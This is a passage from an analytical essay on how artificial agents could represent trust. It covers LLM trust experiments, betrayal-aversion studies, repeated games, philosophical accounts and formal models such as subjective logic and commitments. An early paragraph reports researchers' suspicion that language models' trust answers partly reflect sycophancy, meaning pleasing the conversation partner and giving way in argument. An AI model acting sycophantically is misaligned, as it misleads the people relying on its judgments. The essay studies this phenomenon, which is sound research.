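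The measures often moved in different directions. When the trustor's instructions described the trustee as a trusted confidant and the two had also made small talk, the trustor's faith score rose by 12 percentage points on average across the models. It also changed its answers to contested questions 18 points more often, but invested 13 points less of its budget when the stakes were high.

For the 2026 version of the study, Buyl and colleagues ranked the 24 methods by their effect on each measure and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The rankings for the two persuasion tasks matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. Those for the three questionnaire scales matched moderately (0.34 to 0.64), and those for the three investment budgets matched less well (0.18 to 0.52). The 21 correlations between measures of different kinds ranged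 from −0.54 to 0.13, and all but one were negative.

Most of the negative correlations are weak. With 24 methods, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 21 are. Both involve the medium-stakes investment game, which correlated at −0.54 with faith and −0.42 with predictability. So there is better evidence that the measures are unrelated than that they are opposed. It's also debatable whether all three measure trust. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers partly reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to please whoever it is talking to, which could also make it give way in an argument. The pattern isn't unique to machines either, since social scientists have reached conflicting conclusions about whether people's answers to trust surveys match their behaviour in trust games.

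Asking a model how much it trusts its partner is a poor way to predict how much money it will hand over or how easily the partner will persuade it. A reductionist could accept this and say that the measures concern different tasks, each with its own probability. But that is an argument for keeping several numbers for each partner rather than one. The study also cannot show how a stored score would have performed, because the models in these experiments carried nothing over between conversations.

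### Betrayal and bad luck

Human experiments raise a different problem with using a single number. On Coleman's view, a 30% chance of success should count the same whether it comes from a trustee's character or from a bag of marbles. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) compared the two. The trustor could choose a safe $10 for each player or trust the trustee, who could then choose $15 for each of them or take $22 and leave the trustor $8.

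Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustors how likely a trustworthy partner would have to be before they would give up the safe $10, rather than asking for a yes or no. If the share of trustworthy trustees in the session reached that minimum, the trustor's own trustee decided the outcome. Otherwise the trustor got the $10. A trustor who cares only about average winnings should name 2/7, or about 0.29, because trusting risks $2 to gain $5.

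Two other groups faced lotteries with the same payoffs for the person deciding. In one group, the lottery also paid a passive second person whatever a trustee would have received. This design separated a dislike of being betrayed from feelings about the other person's earnings.

| What decided the outcome | People deciding | Mean minimum probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trustee | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
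| Chance, with a passive second person | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Chance alone | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

People demanded much better odds when the outcome depended on a trustee than when it depended on chance (significant at the 1% level). Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the difference to betrayal aversion, meaning that people mind losing money to someone who abuses their trust more than losing the same amount to bad luck. Only 9 of the 31 trustees were trustworthy, a much smaller share than a typical trustor demanded.

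Coleman's rule can account for this result if L, the loss, can differ from the money lost. If one risk-neutral trustor had named the average of 0.54, L/G would be 0.54/0.46, or 1.17, and with G at $5, L would be about $5.90. The same calculation gives about $2.35 for the lottery with a second person, although the loss in money was $2 in both. The rule can therefore still use the probability p when people are averse to betrayal, but p and the money at stake are not enough to predict whether they will trust. One also has to know whether a person or chance controls the outcome. An artificial agent that does not mind being betrayed can ignore this distinction when it makes its own decisions, but not when it predicts whether a human will trust it.

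In *Betrayal Aversion*, a follow-up in six countries including Brazil and Oman, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues again found that people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on another person than on chance. The first of two experiments in *Group identity and betrayal* also found betrayal aversion, which was no stronger towards outsiders than towards members of a participant's own group.

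*Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) got nearly the opposite result by asking for a direct decision. Each trustor had $5 to keep or hand over to a trustee. If the trustor handed it over, the trustee got $20 and either kept it all or returned $10. The researchers told 35 trustors that the chance of getting $10 back was 46%, and 40 others that it was 80%. The trustors also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery that paid $10 with the same probability.

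| Chance of success | Trusted the trustee | Bet on the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |

With a 46% chance of a return, handing over the $5 brought back $4.60 on average, yet nearly twice as many people took that risk with a trustee as with the lottery. Better odds raised betting by 49 percentage points but trusting by only 16, which was not statistically significant. A threshold for p therefore describes these people's bets well but their trust rather badly, though the groups were small and the true effect on trust could be larger.

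Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both findings are genuine. People dislike being betrayed, so they set demanding terms when asked what it would take for them to trust. But once they face a particular person, they dislike showing distrust even more. In another of their studies, over 60% of trustors handed over the money when they already had a partner, and roughly 35% did when they would get a partner only by handing it over. One difference between the designs complicates the comparison. A trustee whom nobody trusted got $10 in the 2004 experiment and nothing in this one, so some people may have trusted to avoid leaving the other person with nothing. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite lottery experiments in which such a difference hardly affected people's choices.

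Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, object to the 2004 method. The trustors did not know what share of the trustees was trustworthy, and most people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Bohnet and her co-authors had argued that this could not affect the stated minimum, because a trustor should judge each possible share separately. Li and colleagues reply that people who are sensitive to unknown odds often don't reason that way, and they construct an example in which unknown odds alone produce the 2004 pattern. In their own experiment, which controlled for attitudes to unknown odds, they found no betrayal aversion. Instead, people were less sensitive to differences in likelihood when the outcome depended on another person's trustworthiness. Such people prefer to bet on chance when success is likely and on a person when it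 is unlikely.

The 2011 results look somewhat like that, with more trusting than betting at 46% and slightly less at 80%. But Fetchenhauer and Dunning told their participants the odds, so unknown odds can't be the whole explanation. Betrayal aversion is therefore part of a dispute over what besides the odds affects trust. In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues list four influences that earlier studies had suggested. One is beliefs about the chance that the trustee will reciprocate, which is Gambetta's number. The other three are attitudes to risk, preferences about how money is shared, and betrayal aversion.

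### Two defences of the number

One defence of using a single number is that any finite record can be coded as one real number. For example, A could write 1 for each kept promise and 2 for each broken one, and put the digits after a decimal point. Two kept promises followed by a broken one become 0.112. A can recover the whole sequence from this number, so it passes the sufficiency test whenever the full record does.

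With this code, one number is enough, but only as a record rather than a scalar. A partner that has broken its only promise has 0.2 and one that has kept its only promise has 0.1, so a higher number doesn't mean more trust.

Requiring higher numbers to mean more trust does not quite rule out the trick. A could write the beta score to two decimal places and append the coded history, so that the newcomer becomes 0.7511 and B, whose two broken promises came last, becomes 0.751111111122. Higher numbers would now mostly mean more trust, and they would still contain the record. But the two numbers differ by only about 0.00001, while if each agent then broke a promise, the newcomer's score would fall to 0.60 and B's to 0.69. An agent that uses such a number has to read its digits as a record. An ordinary scalar works by its size alone, so a difference that small should barely affect what the agent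 does next.

Repeated-game theory offers a better defence of using a single number, because the size of its numbers matters. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation earn each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earn each 1, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Both players cooperate unless one defects, in which case both defect for the next two rounds and then return to cooperation. While they cooperate, each has a continuation value, or expected total from that point on, of 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 points. With two rounds of punishment left, the value is 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 15 = 11.4. With one round left, it is 1 + 0.8 × 15 = 13.

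The rule is stable because a player who defects during cooperation gets 5 points now and a continuation value of 11.4 from the next round, for a total of 5 + 0.8 × 11.4 = 14.12, which is less than the 15 from continuing to cooperate. A single round of punishment would not be enough, since defecting would then bring 5 + 0.8 × 13 = 15.4.

A player who remembered only the number 13 would still know to defect this round and replace 13 with 15. A player at 15 cooperates, then stays at 15 if both players cooperated and switches to 11.4 if either defected. These three values pass both parts of the test. They are also ordered, measured in expected points, and indicate how much punishment remains, which seems like the kind of fact that calls for a relational record.

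Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti gave the general theory in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990). In their games, players see only a public signal that may misrepresent what the others did. A plan is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it alone. The payoffs from any such plan can be split into what the players get this round and their continuation values, which are what they can expect from later rounds after each possible signal. The continuation values can themselves be sustained in equilibrium, so the players can use their current values, one for each player, in place of the entire history. In the example, the two players' values are always equal, so one number is enough.

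This is the strongest case for a small numerical state, but the number measures what the relationship is worth, not how far the partner can be trusted. It could be high because the gains are large, even if the partner is unreliable. It also works only for players who already share a plan, since 13 means "defect once more" only under the two-round rule. The players in this example also have nothing to learn about each other. If A doesn't know whether B broke a promise through bad luck or incompetence, the value of continuing with B depends on what A believes about B's ability. A then has to store that belief too, with its own record of domains, causes and order.

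The signal must also be public. Suppose B cooperates, but A's record wrongly shows a defection that B doesn't know about. A's number drops to 11.4 while B's stays at 15. A defects in the next round to punish B, and B takes this as an unprovoked defection.

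## Trust as an attitude between two parties

In the models discussed so far, when B sees A defect for no apparent reason, B lowers its numerical estimate of A. People in B's position usually also hold the defection against A and think that A owes them an explanation. Many philosophers take this response as a sign that trust is an attitude between two parties rather than an estimate one makes of the other. They disagree about the basic form of the attitude and about what distinguishes it from reliance.

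### How many places trust has

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which started the modern philosophical debate, is about one person trusting another with something valuable. Katherine Hawley (2014) also starts from two people and a task. Hieronymi's *The Reasons of Trust* (2008) also studies the form "A trusts B to do X", though she doesn't claim that the other forms derive from it. An agent built on this form would keep an entry for each combination of partner and task. To determine whether it trusted B in general, it would use those entries.

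Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton (2017) instead treat "A trusts B" as fundamental. They compare trust to love and friendship, which also hold between two people without specifying a task. Paul Faulkner (2015) goes further and treats "A is trusting" as fundamental. An agent built on Faulkner's view would store a fact about itself, and the closest equivalent in the algorithms is the prior. Suppose a trusting agent treats every newcomer as if it had already kept three promises. A stranger then scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, and B, with eight promises kept and two broken, also scores 0.8. A score of 0.8 is enough for the job with the $180 late fee, which A declined when B's score was 0.75.

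*Trust within Limits* (2018) defends a middle position, in which the basic form of trust is "A trusts B in domain D". It argues that only trust of this form can explain how trust relates to distrust, trustworthiness and belief in someone's goodwill. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, adds context to the relation. He used to lend his car to a friend who had got his licence in a quiet suburb, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive the car alone, but only near home. One could get the same result by describing the task more narrowly, as "driving in the suburbs", and Kearns anticipates this objection.

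| Basic form | Defender | What an agent would store |
|---|---|---|
| A trusts B to do X | Baier, Hawley | An entry for each partner and task |
| A trusts B to do X in context C | Kearns | The same, with the conditions under which each entry holds |
| A trusts B in domain D | *Trust within Limits* | An entry for each partner and kind of work |
| A trusts B | Domenicucci and Holton | One entry for each partner |
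| A is trusting | Faulkner | One setting for the agent, which applies to everyone |

Faulkner's argument depends on distinguishing attitudes from actions. He thinks that "A trusts B" and "A is trusting" describe pure attitudes, whereas "A trusts B to do X" describes a hybrid, the act of relying on B with a certain attitude. If so, the task-specific form can't be the source of the other two. Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replies that one can trust someone to do something without relying on them. In one of his examples, a man planning a party accepts his friend Tom's offer to bring the drinks only because Tom is fragile and needs to feel needed. The man isn't relying on Tom, but he believes that Tom has committed himself and will keep his word for that reason. If Tom let him down, he would be disappointed in Tom and not just about the drinks. Noonan concludes that task-specific trust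 consists of believing that B has a commitment and that B will meet it because it is a commitment.

Faulkner also points out that "A trusts B" doesn't mean A trusts B to do everything, or merely something, or everything on some fixed list. Noonan answers that the context supplies the list. A father who says he trusts his son has in mind actions that matter to the family, such as giving his father a lift. Faulkner's example of infants is harder to answer, since they seem to trust their mothers without any idea of a commitment. Noonan says an infant merely believes its mother will act, much as a dog expects its master to feed it. This makes infant trust a kind of reliance, although Baier thought any adequate account of trust had to cover the trust of small children.

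The two also disagree about distrust. Faulkner notes that nobody says "A distrusts B to do X", which would be odd if the task-specific form of trust were basic. For Noonan, distrust combines the belief that someone has a commitment with doubt that they will meet it. People don't distrust a car mechanic for not delivering the post, but they may distrust a postman who is afraid of their dog. A beta score can't distinguish distrust from the neutral "wait and see" attitude that D’Cruz describes in *Trust and Distrust*. It gives 0.5 both to a stranger and to a partner that has kept five promises and broken five, though A has reason to distrust only the partner.

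Noonan seems to have the better argument, at least about the hybrid. He claims that the facts about particular tasks settle whether A trusts B in general, but that doesn't help an agent decide what to do when it has no entry for a task. If A has never given B a tax return, A has to guess from B's other work or from how A treats strangers, so the two-place and one-place forms are still useful. A statistical model could keep all three levels, with a default for strangers, an adjustment for B, and a further adjustment for B's tax returns that gains weight as evidence arrives. An engineer could build this without deciding which level is fundamental.

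### What trust adds to reliance

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates Baier's distinction between trust and reliance with the example of a colleague who passes your door at five to twelve every day. You may come to rely on this as a signal to leave for class, but you can't reasonably criticise them if one day they don't pass. If they had promised to knock and then didn't, you would feel betrayed.

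Philosophers explain the difference in at least six ways, and a promise from B's record can be used to test them. Most of these accounts concern people, so suppose that A and B are people. B promised A to recheck every foreign-currency bill by the end of the month. B had time for the work but took a better-paid job from another client and didn't tell A, who then paid a forged bill.

For Baier, A was counting on B's goodwill. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, explains goodwill as caring about A's interests because they are A's. B's choice of the other job suggests that B cared too little, and this makes the broken promise a betrayal. If B had missed the deadline because of a hospital stay, A would have learned nothing about B's goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill, and A could have trusted B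 in the same way.

Karen Jones (1996) described trust as optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On her account, it therefore matters whether B knew that A was waiting for the recheck. If B knew and took the other job anyway, A's expectation was wrong. If B thought that A had cancelled the recheck, B's failure to do it is little evidence of how B responds to being counted on.

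Holton's earlier account (1994) defines trust as reliance from a "participant stance", the stance people take towards those they hold responsible and can therefore resent or thank. A trusted B if A relied on the recheck and was ready to feel betrayed, even if A doubted that B would finish. This excludes a burglar who relies on B to leave the office at six. He will be annoyed if B works late, but B hasn't betrayed him. The account leaves open when a feeling of betrayal is justified.

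Hawley answers that they are right when the other person had a commitment. On her account, to trust B is to believe that B has a commitment and to rely on B to meet it. The test case fits this easily, because B made a promise and broke it. If B had only been in the habit of rechecking those bills, A would have had no complaint. Noonan retells Hawley's example of a man who lives on the leftovers from a colleague's packed lunches. He may go hungry if the colleague starts to pack less, but the colleague never committed to feeding him.

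Hawley's account ignores motives, so it has trouble with promises kept for bad reasons. In one of Kelsall's cases, John tells Charlie a secret, thinking that Charlie is a close friend. Charlie keeps it only because John is rich and well connected. On Hawley's account, Charlie is trustworthy because he met his commitment, but many people would disagree. Kelsall's solution is that John trusted Charlie both to keep the secret and as a friend, and the friendship calls for a particular motive. A bank clerk who kept the same secret because it was part of the job might be perfectly trustworthy. If Kelsall is right, an agent should record what kind of relationship it has with each partner, because the same conduct can meet the terms of one relationship and violate those of another.

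Russell Hardin (2002) offered the account closest to Coleman's, which he called encapsulated interest. In his view, A trusts B when A thinks that B has an interest in looking after A's interests, typically because B wants the relationship to continue. In the test case, A overestimated how much its future business was worth to B. That business, which repeated-game theory would call the continuation value, was worth too little to outweigh the other client's fee. Hardin's account explains why B broke the promise, but not why A should feel betrayed rather than mistaken. Williamson would have denied that such a calculation was trust. Kelsall notes that Hardin's account can't exclude Charlie either, since a desire to stay in John's favour is the kind of interest Hardin had in mind.

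Nguyen describes another form of trust that exists alongside these. He defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". This combines a disposition to take for granted that X will do P with a disposition to resist reopening the question. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, has stopped thinking about it. In the test case, A trusted B in this sense if it had stopped thinking about the recheck, but merely relied on B if it was asking for news every morning.

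Nguyen's best evidence that trust is more than a belief that someone will probably act reliably is his own car accident. Another driver swerved across a country highway and hit him head-on. Afterwards, he thought as well of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

A program could have something similar. Suppose A stops rechecking $100 invoices when B's score rises above 0.98 and starts again only if it falls below 0.95. At 0.96, A's behavior depends on whether it has already stopped checking, so A needs to store one bit in addition to the score. Coleman's rule would have A recheck at 0.96, because an unchecked invoice costs $4 on average and a recheck costs $2. But Nguyen thinks people adopt unquestioning attitudes because their time and attention are limited. A's policy could make sense if reconsidering B before every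 invoice cost more than the $2 it saved.

### Trusting because trust is useful

People often have reasons to trust someone that are unrelated to whether that person will do what they are trusted to do. A manager may want to build up a team, or a friend may want to avoid causing offence. Hieronymi argues that these are never the reasons for which one person trusts another to do something.

Hieronymi starts from the claim that A fully trusts B to do something only if A believes that B will do it. Reasons for a belief have to bear on whether it is true, and the usefulness of trusting B doesn't bear on whether B will recheck the bills. It may still give A a good reason to hand them over. Hieronymi calls acting in spite of one's doubts "entrusting". She concludes that the more A needs such reasons to make up for its doubts, the less A trusts B.

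Holton uses the example of a trust circle, a drama exercise in which someone closes their eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. He thinks people can decide to trust the group even when they are very unsure that anyone will catch them. Hieronymi replies that they are only deciding to fall, and compares this with the case of a friend who is accused of a serious mistake and asks you to believe that she is innocent. You can give her the benefit of the doubt and act as if she were innocent, but you can't make yourself believe her just because it would be good for the friendship.

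Hieronymi also compares how betrayal feels in two cases. In both, you tell me a secret and I repeat it. In the first, you were sure I would keep it. In the second, you had doubts but confided in me because you wanted to strengthen our friendship. The first betrayal seems worse, although the secret and my conduct were the same. Hieronymi takes this as a sign that there was more trust to betray in the first case.

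An opponent can say that handing something precious to a person you doubt is trusting them a great deal. Hieronymi accepts that people talk this way and presents her stricter notion as a refinement of ordinary usage. Her argument therefore won't persuade anyone who measures trust by how much the trustor puts at risk.

Whichever word one prefers, the distinction affects what an agent should store. In the example of the four batches, A gave the newcomer the first batch at an expected loss because it might learn something. In Hieronymi's terms, A entrusted the newcomer with the batch. A programmer could get the same behaviour by raising the newcomer's score from 0.75 to 0.80, but A would then overestimate the newcomer in every other decision, even those where it had nothing to learn. The agent should therefore store the value of trying a partner separately from its estimate of what the partner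 will do.

### Trust that changes the trustee

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2017) start from the idea that people respond to being trusted, and they understand trustworthiness as a capacity to respond to other people's dependence. Kelsall explains that this capacity is dependable if it works in many situations, and durable if fear or a bribe doesn't easily disrupt it. On this view, a checker is dependable but not durable if it works carefully whenever a client relies on it, but stops doing so when somebody offers it money.

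If trustworthiness is a capacity to respond, trusting someone can help make them trustworthy. In McGeer's example, which Kearns recounts, parents lend a teenager the house or the family car, knowing that the teenager may let them down but hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Pettit had earlier suggested a less noble mechanism, which is that people want others to think well of them. By openly relying on you, someone shows a good opinion of you, which you can lose by letting them down. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a blog post by one of McGeer and Pettit's collaborators, calls this kind of trust a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that it may lead people only to simulate trustworthiness.

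Results from the trust game give some support to this. In Croson and Buchan's study, receivers returned a larger proportion of the money when senders had passed them more, although these receivers also had more to share.

Coleman's rule treats p as a fact about B that A tries to discover, but if McGeer and Pettit are right, p depends partly on what A does. Suppose B gets 90% of invoices right when A rechecks everything, and 99% right when A leaves the decision to B. If each error loses the full $100 invoice and each recheck costs $2, trusting B costs $1 per invoice on average. But an agent that has always rechecked has seen only 90% accuracy, so it expects to lose $10 per unchecked invoice and keeps rechecking. It never finds out that it is wasting $1 on each one. An agent that trusted B from the start would see 99% accuracy and keep trusting it, although both agents have measured B accurately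 under their own policies.

More data of the same kind won't help the first agent. It needs separate success rates for B's checked and unchecked work, and it has to leave some invoices unchecked to learn the second rate. Separate rates would also show the opposite effect, since some checkers become careless when nobody checks their work.

This complicates Hieronymi's argument. If A's reliance on B makes B more likely to do a job, then A can take that reliance into account in forming a belief about whether B will do it. Hieronymi allows for this. She tentatively suggests that a trusting belief rests centrally on the reason A's reliance gives B, against a background assumption that B is trustworthy. On her view, A still cannot base the belief on the mere thought that it would be good to trust B.

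Her account also suggests why trust of McGeer's kind may fail. Hieronymi points out that people who learn that someone trusted them only to improve the relationship may feel distrusted, and may resent the gesture as high-handed if they think the other person's doubts were unreasonable. If the teenager behaves well because their parents seem to think well of them, discovering the parents' doubts could undo the effect. But Hieronymi adds that someone who finds the doubts reasonable may welcome the gesture and try to earn the trust.

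### Whether a program can be a party

The simplest objection is to treating a program as a trustee. A program that cares about nobody has no goodwill, and resentment towards it seems misplaced if it isn't responsible for what it does. Mark Ryan argued along these lines in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but not trust it. A program also seems unable to be a trustor in Holton's sense if it can't feel betrayed. Jones allows trust in artificial agents, but she had in mind bodies such as firms and governments, which have wills in a broad sense. She thought that people could only rely on machinery, not trust it.

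The other accounts require less. In Nguyen's sense of trust, people can trust a rope or the ground, so they can certainly trust a program. Nguyen rejects the objection that someone who feels betrayed by a phone is really blaming its maker. He replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, not about the manufacturer's intentions, and that the people who build machine-learning systems often don't understand how they work. For Noonan, whether A trusts B depends on what A believes about B, so a person could trust even a bookcase if they thought it was someone under a spell. A user who believes that a program has made a commitment can therefore trust it, even if the belief is false.

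Mariarosaria Taddeo (2010) proposed an account of trust for artificial agents, which she called e-trust, that doesn't require either party to feel anything. The trustor rates possible trustees by how often they have succeeded and delegates a task to one it considers trustworthy. E-trust is the property this delegation has of benefiting the trustor, which reaches its goal without doing or supervising the work. Taddeo describes the property as second-order because it belongs to a relation, such as buying or exchanging information.

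One objection to e-trust is that it is only reliance. Hieronymi, borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Moran, says that someone who believes a friend only because of her record of accuracy is treating her "like a good thermometer". A trustor that consults success rates treats its trustees the same way. In e-trust the trustor also stops supervising, which brings it close to Nguyen's account, but the trustor still has no basis for a complaint when a trustee fails.

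A program could come closer to Hawley's account without having feelings. Suppose B misses the deadline for the recheck because A sent it the files two weeks late. An agent that records only successes and failures counts this against B, but one that also records who owed what to whom can detect that A broke its own commitment first, excuse B and set a new deadline. If B has the files and still misses the new deadline, the agent can ask for an explanation and stop sending B urgent work. Ryan could still say that the agent was only acting as if it trusted B. Noonan's version of trust requires no feelings, so for him the question would be whether the agent's records amount to beliefs about B's commitments.

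## Ways to represent a relationship in an agent

An agent that records who owed what can excuse a late delivery, whereas an agent that only counts successes would treat it as a failure. Designers have proposed storing many other things, either alongside a score or instead of one. The example of a single difficult partner shows how they differ.

Suppose agent K translates contracts for A's firm. It has translated 16, all well. Four contained confidential prices. K kept three sets of prices secret but let a supplier see the fourth. K apologised and promised to tell A exactly who had seen those prices. It also owes A the translation of a lease that A has already paid for. A now has another contract with confidential prices and will give it to K only if the chance that all goes well is at least 0.8. A wants to know whether to give K this contract, what K still owes, and what would restore A's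 trust.

A single beta score for everything K has done gives the wrong answer to the first question. With 19 good outcomes and one bad one, K scores 20/22, or 0.91, and gets the contract. If A keeps separate scores, K has 17/18 (0.94) for translating and 4/6 (0.67) for keeping secrets. The new job requires both, so K's chance of success is only 0.63 if the two are independent.

### Opinions that include doubt

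Audun Jøsang's subjective logic replaces each score with an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), p good outcomes and n bad ones give a belief of p/(p + n + 2), a disbelief of n/(p + n + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(p + n + 2). A's opinion of K's discretion is therefore (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). A partner that has broken five promises out of ten gets (0.42, 0.42, 0.17) and a stranger gets (0, 0, 1), so A can tell a bad record from no record, which it couldn't do with a beta score.

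To get a probability from an opinion, A multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. The base rate is the probability A would assign with no evidence. At a base rate of 0.5, K's score for discretion is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67, the same as the beta score. An opinion thus contains the same information as two counts and an adjustable prior. According to *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019), the base rate may come from prejudice, preference or hearsay. If gossip led A to set it at 0.9, K's score would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 without any new evidence about K.

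Subjective logic also has rules for using other agents' reports. Suppose C reports that K has kept all eight of C's secrets, which is an opinion of (0.8, 0, 0.2), and A's opinion of C as a witness is (0.5, 0, 0.5). A first discounts the report, usually by multiplying C's belief and disbelief by A's belief in C and treating the rest as uncertainty, which leaves (0.4, 0, 0.6). A then fuses this with its own opinion by adding up the evidence. After discounting, C's eight kept secrets count as one and a third, so the probability A gives to K keeping a secret rises from 0.67 to 0.73. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) explains that discounting raises uncertainty and fusion lowers it.

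*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) examines a simpler discounting rule under which a source that is certain a claim is false always produces complete disbelief, however little A trusts the source, so any liar could ruin K's standing. Fusion assumes that the opinions are independent. If C had heard about the leak from A, A would count it twice. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) describes how to subtract one source from a fused opinion. A could use this to remove C's report if C turned out to be lying, but only if A had stored C's contribution separately.

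With one opinion of K's translating and another of K's discretion, A can answer the question about the new contract, but it has no record of the lease. K can repair the trust only through more good outcomes. Seven more confidential translations without a leak would raise K's chance of success to 0.81. But A won't give K confidential work until the figure reaches 0.8, so K can't regain A's trust.

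### Trust as a function over tasks

Separate opinions, like separate scores, require A to decide in advance which tasks belong together. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) instead treated trust as a function that takes a description of any task and returns a number between 0 and 1. They first studied how people's trust in a robot carries over between tasks. In two experiments, one with a household robot and one with a simulated self-driving car, 32 participants watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it with those tasks and others.

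Trust ratings for household tasks of the same kind as the observed ones differed from the observed tasks' ratings by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of another kind. People who had seen a success also extended their trust to easier tasks more readily than to harder ones.

Soh and colleagues then built models to predict these ratings. Each model represents tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. In one version, an observed success raises trust in every other task by an amount that shrinks with distance. In another, a neural network stores the history as a list of numbers (a vector) and combines it with the task's vector to predict trust. A hybrid of the two did best overall. For tasks left out of training, the hybrid's average error was 0.156 in the household and 0.163 in driving, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a single trust value for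 all tasks had errors of 0.195 and 0.222. The hybrid's advantage was smaller for new people doing familiar household tasks, with an error of 0.158 against 0.182.

The function's predictions depend on how well the tasks are described. Soh and colleagues described each task by averaging numerical representations of its words. After the robot had navigated around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model gave a sensible 0.61 for picking up a banana, but it also gave 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". For K, the new contract and the lease would have very similar descriptions, so the function would probably recommend K and miss the risk of a leak. It also records only success or failure for each task, so it cannot show that K translated a contract well but leaked its prices. Soh and colleagues assumed that robots do not deceive people and left trust in a robot's intentions to later work.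 Their model also predicts how much people trust a robot, which may differ from how much they should trust it.

### Beliefs about what kind of partner K is

A could use K's record to infer K's type, which in game theory is a hidden characteristic that affects how a player behaves. Suppose A considers two types equally likely at first: a discreet partner, which keeps 95% of its secrets, and a leaky one, which keeps 50%. After three kept secrets and one leak, the probability that K is discreet is 0.41 by Bayes' rule. The probability that K keeps the next secret is then 0.41 × 0.95 + 0.59 × 0.50 = 0.68, close to the beta score.

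A can now use evidence that is neither a success nor a failure, such as an apology. If 90% of discreet partners would apologise after a leak but only 30% of leaky ones would, K's apology raises the probability that it is discreet to 0.67 and the probability that it keeps the next secret to 0.80. Three more kept secrets without an apology would have raised the probability of keeping the next one to 0.87. A can therefore compare possible steps towards repair by how much each would change its estimates. If leaky partners learned to apologise as often as discreet ones, an apology would not change A's estimates.

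When A has no history with a partner, it needs another basis for guessing the partner's type. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring trust as the number of values the two agents share minus the number of the trustor's values that conflict with the trustee's. If A and K both care about accuracy and speed, but A values secrecy and K values openness, A's trust in K is 2 − 1 = 1. This assumes that A knows K's values and that all of them matter equally. The second assumption fails for a confidential contract, where the conflict over secrecy should clearly outweigh the two agreements.

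As B's late batches showed, A may also need an estimate of what its partner expects from it. If A can see that K expects to be dropped because of the leak, it can tell K that more work will follow if the lease arrives on time. A then has to update this estimate whenever K observes something new. K may also be estimating what A expects, so a designer has to decide how many levels of such estimates to model. The list of types is also a weakness. If K keeps secrets except when a supplier pays for them, it is neither discreet nor leaky as A defines them, and more evidence will only make A more confident in a wrong answer.

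### Beliefs about ability and will

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone divided trust into parts that explain why the trustor expects success. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) summarises this account as a "composite mental attitude". The trustor has a goal and believes that the trustee is able and willing to do something that will achieve it. For the new contract, A's goal is to get an English text while keeping the prices secret. A believes that K can translate, but doubts that K can or will keep the prices to itself.

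As with the three checkers who failed for different reasons, A's response should depend on the cause of the leak. Securing K's unprotected mailbox would restore A's trust if a supplier had found the prices there, but not if K had traded them for work. This makes the structure more informative about repair than a set of opinions, if A can find out the cause.

In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) wrote conditions of this kind in a formal language that lets a program prove properties of the model. Their model adds an entry of the form "A trusts K with this task" only if K can do the task now, A knows what K can do, and K has committed to doing it. A good past record isn't enough: in their example, a delivery vehicle may have completed every earlier trip but have too little battery for the next one, or be busy with someone else's goods.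 Likewise, K may be unable to take the contract because it is still working on the lease. The model uses public commitments in place of intentions, which agents may have good reason to keep private.

Their conditions give only a yes or a no, and the basic model assumes that agents share information and know each other's abilities perfectly. A has trouble with K largely because it lacks such knowledge. Debnath and colleagues also point out that hand-written rules about other agents' beliefs and goals often fail in changing environments.

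### Commitments and their life cycle

Munindar Singh's work on social commitments starts from obligations rather than expectations, and a 1999 paper of his set out the main concepts. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) gives the usual form as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning the debtor will bring about the consequent for the creditor if the antecedent holds. K's promise to translate the lease is C(K, A, A pays $200, K delivers the lease), where the order of the names shows that K is the one obligated to A.

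A commitment changes status as events occur. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship goods if the customer pays. Payment within ten units of time "detaches" the commitment, which means the merchant owes the goods unconditionally; otherwise it expires. The merchant discharges the commitment by shipping within five units of the payment, and violates it by missing that deadline. If A paid K on Monday and K has until Friday, then on Wednesday K owes the lease but isn't late, which A couldn't work out from a probability of success, however accurate.

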